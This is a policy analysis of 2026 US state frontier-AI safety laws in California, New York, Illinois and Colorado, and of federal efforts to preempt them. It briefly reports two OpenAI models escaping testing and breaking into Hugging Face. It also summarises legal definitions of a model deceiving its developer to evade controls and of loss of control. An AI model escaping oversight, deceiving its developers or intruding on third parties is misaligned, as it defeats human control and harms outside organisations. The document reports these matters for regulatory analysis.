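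*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favorable view of SB 53, treating it mainly as a way to produce evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, they choose how to manage risks. They must disclose what they did, and the state checks their claims. Legislators can then use the results to write better rules. On this view, it matters less that the law itself sets few standards.

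The study also says California has yet to build much of its system for checking companies. The state still has to make basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues think it needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Their criticism carries some weight because they are sympathetic to the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose report inspired the law and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

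### The incident the law did not cover

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the three groups that sponsored SB 53, told KQED that the breach was the first very big example of a highly capable model harming a third party in this way. State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

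The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's computers does not by itself meet that description.

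SB 1047 might well have covered the breach. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a model's controls, provided that the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but if it was met, the company would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. This is the clearest practical drawback so far of the compromise that produced SB 53.

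On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

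According to The New Republic, OpenAI had previously asked Newsom to treat it as complying with California's requirements because it had signed a voluntary European code of conduct. SB 53 lets companies follow other rules in place of California's only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal and at least as strict.

OpenAI's change of position does not necessarily mean it now favors strict regulation. Its proposed definition closely fits the July breach and would leave out many other ways a model might escape control. The company was already rewriting its own safety rules, so a legal duty would mostly have required its competitors to do what it expected to do anyway. Even so, its request removed one of the usual obstacles to amending the law.

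### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the bill, which was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

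Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, did not act on the bill for six months. New York governors often sign a bill after the legislature agrees to pass certain changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session. Hochul used this practice to bring the act much closer to SB 53, which Newsom had by then signed and was promoting as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. She signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature passed the changes in early 2026.

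The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on computing costs with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. As first passed, the act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendments delayed this to January 1, 2027.

New York kept or gained some provisions stronger than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments also created an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers. A dedicated office should make enforcement more likely than in California, where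 emergency officials receive the reports and the Attorney General has many other laws to enforce. However, a hostile governor or legislature could defund the office.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had twice dropped an audit requirement.

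Audits address SB 53's main weakness, that outsiders can see only what a company publishes. They may also benefit people outside Illinois, since a company that has to show an auditor how it tests its models is unlikely to test them differently for users in California. The audits will reveal more if auditors have good access and are independent, but companies have an interest in choosing lenient ones.

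Because the audit requirement starts late, legislators, who will meet throughout 2027, can postpone or remove it before any developer has paid for an audit. The rest of the law mostly avoids this risk. Colorado's legislature replaced its own AI law before the original took effect. But the delay also gives auditors time to develop standards and hire people who understand frontier models.

Illinois's law also shows that a provision dropped from one state's bill can become law in another. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right research group, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is some evidence that the basic approach, at least in its mild form, has support outside the Democratic Party.

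### When the laws were weakened

Nearly all the weakening in California happened before SB 53 became law. Newsom's veto removed the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the large fines, and the amendments of September 2025 removed the later audits and narrowed the rules on incidents and whistleblowers. New York is less clear-cut, but Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act belong with the concessions that supporters made to get a law. The changes came after the legislature had passed the act, and legislators enacted them after she had signed it. But she agreed to sign only because she expected them, and the original version never applied to anyone.

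By December 2026, none of the three states had weakened its law after settling the final text. That record doesn't include the concessions supporters made beforehand, which may partly explain why the laws stayed intact. Companies have less reason to fight a law that requires a document they already publish and limits fines to $1 million. If SB 1047 had become law, developers might have spent 2025 trying to repeal it.

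The breaches of 2026 increased the pressure to strengthen the laws. On September 4, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, called on AI companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The order told agencies to work out how California might require independent checks, expand incident reporting and ensure that dangerous models could be shut down.

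In recommendations published on November 18, the agencies proposed that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. On shutdowns, Newsom's government now proposes to go further than SB 1047, the bill he rejected, which required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not give officials a general emergency power to order it.

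These are only recommendations, and most would need new legislation. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of each house agree that it is urgent. SB 53 received that much support in both houses, but a bill with shutdown powers would face more opposition.

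Newsom also signed two bills on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models. A company that passes an assessment can use it as evidence if it is later sued over harm, though the assessment does not settle the case. The criteria for these organizations are due by May 1, 2027. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. If California later requires audits, the organizations and auditors covered by these two laws could carry them out.

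### No change of party control yet

None of these laws has yet faced a change of party control in its own state. Democrats held the governor's office and both houses of the legislature in California, New York and Illinois when the laws passed, and still did in early December 2026. The main threats from Republicans have been federal attempts to override state AI laws.

Term limits prevented Newsom from running again, and California elected a new governor on November 3. CBS News projected that Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, had defeated the Republican Steve Hilton. Becerra had nearly 60% of the vote, according to *Xavier Becerra elected as California’s next governor, AP projects* (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026). California has not had a Republican governor since January 2011, so SB 53 may not be tested under one for years.

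One-party control did not protect the stronger bills, however. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after Democratic members of Congress asked him to, and another Democratic governor removed the strictest parts of the RAISE Act. Becerra could also slow California's plans without any change of party. When he takes office in January 2027, he can drop Newsom's recommendations on his own, but he will need the legislature's approval to change SB 53.

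## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Democrats also controlled Colorado's governorship and both houses of its legislature, but the state replaced its main AI law before companies had to comply with it. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. He signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and companies' duties under the new law begin on January 1, 2027.

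The 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not address weapons, cyberattacks or models escaping human control, so its main supporters were consumer and civil rights advocates. That group overlapped only partly with AI safety advocates. But the law relied on a duty of reasonable care, as California's SB 1047 did, and Colorado is the only one of these states where such a duty became law.

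### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about things like a person's job, housing, credit or health care. It required developers of these systems and "deployers," the organizations that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination. Discrimination included unlawful effects on a protected group as well as unequal treatment, so a company could violate the law without intending to discriminate.

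The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the steps a company could follow to be presumed to have taken reasonable care. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system had probably caused discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact and review the system every year. It also had to tell people when the system played a substantial part in a decision about them, and let them correct their data and appeal.

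Under the act, a large landlord that used software to score rental applications would have had to check each year whether the scores unlawfully disadvantaged, for example, disabled applicants. Rejected applicants could have appealed to a person, if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law.

### From signing to replacement

The legislature passed the bill on the last day of the 2024 session, 28 days after its introduction. The bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills for the two states. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reported that Connecticut's governor threatened a veto as Colorado's bill neared its final votes. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Polis's administration had urged him to settle for a task force.

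Polis wrote to legislators that he was signing "with reservations" about a "complex compliance regime." Some people at the Capitol had expected a veto, but The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he was comfortable with the bill because its effective date of February 1, 2026, left time to improve it. Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself publicly promised to revise the law.

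In May 2025, Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked for the law to be delayed until January 2027, according to xAI's later lawsuit (xAI, 2026). Legislators could not agree on amendments that year. On August 28, 2025, after a special session, the state moved the start date to June 30, 2026. This deferral, 468 days after the signing, was the law's first serious weakening. It gave legislators their whole 2026 regular session, which ended in May, to replace the law before it applied.

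Polis convened a working group that fall, and on March 17, 2026, it released a draft that dropped the requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce risks. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on April 9. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the company's four claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by making xAI change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on fairness, and by compelling disclosures.
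- It regulated business outside Colorado, because it covered any system that affected even one resident.
- Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague.
- It violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by exempting systems that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, on April 24, and made only equal protection claims. It argued that the law compelled discrimination because a developer could avoid statistical disparities between groups only by taking race or sex into account. It also argued that the law's diversity exemption authorized discrimination. According to Proskauer (2026), this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge such laws.

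Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement of the law, and a magistrate judge granted their motion on April 27. Under the order, xAI would not seek an injunction until the attorney general had adopted final rules for the law or its replacement. The attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on the injunction request. No judge had ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

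Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 four days later. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 law had passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old law only from January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties applied from June 30, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the April order halted enforcement in general, while Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, wrote that the attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. The delayed repeal seems to have had little practical effect. In November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the old law "never implemented."

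### How the two laws differ

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the change as a move from assessing systems to notifying people about them.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply |
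| Checking systems | Deployers assess impacts and review systems yearly | None |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Include discrimination risks and how the developer tested for and reduced them | Cover intended uses, types of training data, known limits and human review |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Explaining an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, data sources and how much the AI contributed | Plain description of the AI's role within 30 days |
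| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Disclosing that a consumer is dealing with AI | Any AI system meant to interact with consumers | Only for systems that influence consequential decisions |
| Small businesses | Exemption for those with fewer than 50 full-time employees | No exemption |
| Time to fix a violation | None guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

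The most important loss is the duty to look for discrimination. The old law's yearly reviews could have revealed a bias against a whole group, which an explanation given to one applicant will rarely do. A person turned down for a job can learn that software ranked the applications and can correct an error in the data, but cannot see how the software scored everyone else.

### Why the law failed

Doubts within the state government came first and probably mattered most. Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the law, almost 23 months before xAI sued. Weiser's office had testified that the bill had too few safeguards, but within weeks of the signing he too promised to narrow it. Once the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor had all said they would rewrite the law, companies had good reason to put off spending on compliance.

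The influence of industry lobbying is hard to separate from that of Governor Polis's own views, because he and industry groups made many of the same arguments. A week after the signing, a business coalition thanked Polis for his reservations and told him that the "overwhelming majority" of its concerns remained unaddressed, according to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued that the bill could keep small businesses from using AI tools to compete with larger rivals. Polis had founded internet companies before entering politics, so he may have needed little persuading. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) attributes the changes in substance mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group.

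The long delay before the start date helped the law pass, since Polis might have vetoed one that applied immediately. It also made the law easier to remove, because opponents had two regular sessions and a special session in which to change it. A late start is not enough by itself to undo a law, since New York's RAISE Act also had one and legislators left its final text alone. Governor Hochul had settled her changes to that act before she signed it, whereas Polis signed first and sought his afterward, so the dispute over the content of Colorado's law continued for two years.

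xAI sued 23 days after the working group released its draft, so the lawsuit can't explain the new law's content, though it may partly explain how quickly the replacement passed. Priebe and Riley think the suit and federal pressure hurried legislators in the final two weeks and strengthened the political case for a narrower law. But Brianna Titone, a state representative who cosponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" in Colorado on complicated subjects. Legislators would have had to hurry anyway, because the old law was due to apply on June 30.

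Trump's December 2025 order had specifically criticized Colorado's law, and SB 26-189 removed the provisions he objected to most. This is weak evidence of federal influence, because Polis and business groups had been attacking the same provisions since 2024 and the working group began before the order. Federal pressure probably mattered more by weakening the position of people who wanted to keep the old law. After April 27, defeating the replacement would have left them with a law that the state had agreed not to enforce and that might face years of litigation.

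### Few people to defend it

A law usually gains defenders after it takes effect. Companies that have paid to comply have less to gain from repeal and may not want competitors to avoid the same cost. Auditors and compliance staff earn money from it, officials can cite cases, and people who have used their new rights can tell legislators what they would lose. Colorado's law had almost none of this support. No tenant or job applicant had won an appeal under it, and its supporters had no evidence from the law in operation to answer predictions that it would drive businesses away.

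Colorado's law also required companies to assess the effects of their hiring or lending software in ways that few in the state already did, whereas California's SB 53 built on companies' existing practices.

The law's original supporters also had reservations. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun in 2024 that the law's enforcement provisions were "very weak" and its exemption for small businesses was far too broad, though he still thought it was as good as he could have hoped for. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) recorded no witness opposing the replacement at its first Senate hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition supported it, as did the Colorado Technology Association, which had fought the 2024 law. Consumer Reports, labor groups and the Colorado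 Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

Supporters of the replacement say it protects consumers in a way that businesses can manage. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors argued that people who lose housing, a job or health care because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. The new law is stronger than the old one in a few respects. It covers small businesses, and it requires that human reviewers have the authority to overturn a decision and not simply accept the software's output. It also voids contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

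The new law may last longer than the old one because it has wide support. Business groups helped shape it, and many have publicly endorsed it. But they accepted it partly because it removed the duty they disliked most.

### The replacement before its own start date

By late October 2026, Attorney General Weiser's rules were still in draft, and businesses were asking for another delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rules not apply until at least 12 months after they are final. Weiser's department kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind the state in future cases. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules.

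The state has set aside little money for enforcement. SB 26-189 gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the current budget year, on the assumption that the work will take 0.4 of a full-time position. The department can also use its existing consumer protection staff, but it will have to oversee employers, landlords, lenders and many other organizations. Weiser leaves office in January because of term limits, so his successor will decide how actively to enforce the law.

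The lawsuit could also resume. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law. It reads the April order as letting xAI ask for an injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. The discrimination claims will be harder to make against a law that no longer requires companies to prevent unequal outcomes. The First Amendment objection to compelled disclosures could still apply, since the law now mostly requires disclosure.

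## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Colorado's legislators chose to replace their AI Act, but Congress can override a state law that the state wants to keep. This power, called preemption, is the main outside threat to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and two bipartisan House proposals. None had overridden a state AI law by early December 2026.

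| Attempt | Date | State laws affected | Federal duties offered in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | May–July 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill | November–December 2025 | AI laws in general | Never settled | Leaders left it out |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None | In force; no court ruling against a state law |
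| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | The same, plus emergency orders | Not passed; a sponsor now proposes to protect stronger state laws |

### The moratorium and the defense bill

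House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations in their 2025 budget bill, which passed the House 215–214 on May 22. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that Republicans had exempted laws with criminal penalties after consulting consumer protection groups. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the ban before the vote, but the House Rules Committee defeated her attempt. The House version would have kept California from enforcing SB 53, which the state had not yet enacted, until 2035.

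Supporters of the ban on state AI laws put it in a budget bill because reconciliation requires only a simple majority in the Senate. To satisfy the Byrd rule, senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Several Republican senators and governors still objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they would lose, even though they needed only a simple majority and their party controlled the Senate.

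*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. This time they hoped to attach it to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to accept the language. House leaders left the preemption language out in early December.

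### What an executive order can do to a state law

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

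California had the most to lose because, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because the Constitution gives that power to federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's instructions. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2008, after President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row. Texas refused, and the Court ruled that the president's memorandum could not override the state's rules. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, has made the same argument against each of the administration's moves on state AI laws, according to Broadband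 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration can still sue, but it needs a legal ground other than the order. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. In Colorado the Justice Department relied instead on equal protection, objecting to the state law's duty to prevent discrimination and its exemption for diversity programs. SB 53 has neither provision, so the department would need a different argument against it.

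The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. It rests on the order's theory that a state forces a company to deceive its users by making it alter a model's truthful answers. The FTC would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as preempted where it conflicts with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal on November 29. Even a final version would only announce how the agency reads the law, and courts would not have to agree. The theory also has little bearing on the frontier laws, which require companies to publish documents and report incidents but do not prescribe a model's answers.

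The administration's power to withhold money is also limited, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers unless Congress authorized it. The broadband program may give the Commerce Department more discretion, but a state that lost money would probably sue. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June 14, found no sign that the administration had withheld any money.

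An order can also deter legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit, but the number of bills suggests that this one did not deter them much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois's frontier bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat by saying, "we're pretty independent." However, a count of bills cannot show how many legislators weakened a bill or never wrote one. The AP also reported that legislators had retreated from broad AI regulation to narrower bills because governors had found the earlier bills too burdensome. Some of those governors' vetoes came before the order.

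### What the courts have decided

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on AI election deepfakes because it conflicted with Section 230, an older federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The administration's efforts had produced no such ruling by late November 2026. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would challenge a state's AI law in court, but by then the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado. That case led to an agreed pause in enforcement but no ruling on the law.

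The other main case, *xAI v. Bonta*, was also brought by a company. In late 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used. xAI argued that its choice of data was valuable because competitors did not know it. According to Simpson, the company called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said it also forced xAI to speak against its will. Its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

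The federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In July 2026 California asked that court to uphold the refusal, arguing that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. As of early December, press coverage had reported no step in the case beyond the appeal.

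The refusal is a limited victory for California. To block a law before trial, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, or at least that it has raised serious questions and would suffer much more from the law than the state would from a delay. A company that fails to show this can still win the case later. The case matters for AI safety because SB 53 also makes companies publish information. Simpson thinks the case could set a precedent for striking down or weakening transparency laws across the country. SB 53 would be easier to defend against the trade secrets claim because it lets companies redact trade secrets, but the free speech claim could apply to both laws. xAI's suit does not depend on Trump's executive order, so the risk would remain if a later president revoked the order.

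### The Obernolte–Trahan proposals

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a law that would do what the order could not. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven subjects in the recommendations, including child protection, free speech and preemption. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the administration's demand that Congress override state laws that "impose undue burdens."

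Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him, and wrote that she did so because of Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 4 they and four other members, two from each party, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill.

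Unlike the moratorium, the draft would impose substantial federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes requirements close to SB 53's. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also write CAISI, the federal testing center, into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the center would receive $100 million a year, move out of NIST and license private organizations to audit developers.

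In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that the draft would preempt AB 2013, the training-data law at issue in xAI's suit. States could still enforce laws on the use of AI and general laws that do not single it out.

The number of other laws the draft would preempt depended on how courts read those four words. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training and safety testing. Bullock expected courts to examine a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. A state ban on operating chatbots that encourage children to harm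 themselves, for example, would apply after release, but a court might treat it as a rule about development if companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one, and might preempt child safety laws in many states.

The draft satisfied few people other than its sponsors. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical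 of any strict requirements on companies.

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would preempt less state law but do so permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

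The federal side of the bargain became stronger in several ways. The bill's main duties would apply to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue, so a heavily funded company with modest sales could not avoid them as it can avoid SB 53's. According to the summary, a model escaping its developer's control would be a reportable incident even if no one was killed or hurt, whereas SB 53 requires death or injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face might therefore have qualified. Unlike the three state laws, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

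In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed parts of the bill but objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for federal audits would take years to develop. The group also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Congress has not passed either version. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had just led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan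 published a revised plan that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3. Republicans will then no longer be able to use a budget bill to pass preemption, as they tried to do in 2025, because the majority party controls the budget process. An ordinary preemption bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. If all 44 Republicans supported one, at least 16 Democrats would have to join them, and Democratic leaders would have to bring it to the floor in both houses. Republicans could try again before January 3, while they still hold their majorities, but they would need Democratic votes for anything outside a budget bill.

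The result does not guarantee a stronger federal law. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. But any such bill needs votes from at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

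Trahan's revised plan would set a floor that states could exceed, whereas her earlier bill set a ceiling on the subjects it covered. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. If one law had a shorter deadline but covered fewer companies, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. A floor also gives companies less of what they want from preemption, because they would still have to follow different rules in different states. The bill could therefore lose Republican votes it needs.

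The elections do not affect the litigation task force, the FTC proposal or xAI's appeal. If Congress passes nothing, those will be the main federal pressure on state laws until Trump leaves office in January 2029.

### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a national standard argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of state regulations. The argument is stronger for state AI laws as a whole than for the three frontier laws, whose transparency requirements are nearly identical. A developer that already writes a framework for California needs to do little extra for New York.

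Bullock offers a better reason, which is that the federal government can do things states cannot. xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its practices only in general terms, and California had no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and companies will choose and pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of lenient auditors. Federal officials also already intervene without a law giving them these powers, and in June 2026 they used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market.

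Opponents doubt that the federal replacement would be as strong in practice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the June draft would turn the current minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. Congress has also acted much more slowly than the states, so a federal law written in 2026 might remain unchanged while models became far more dangerous. For this reason, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, despite considering its federal rules the best yet proposed.

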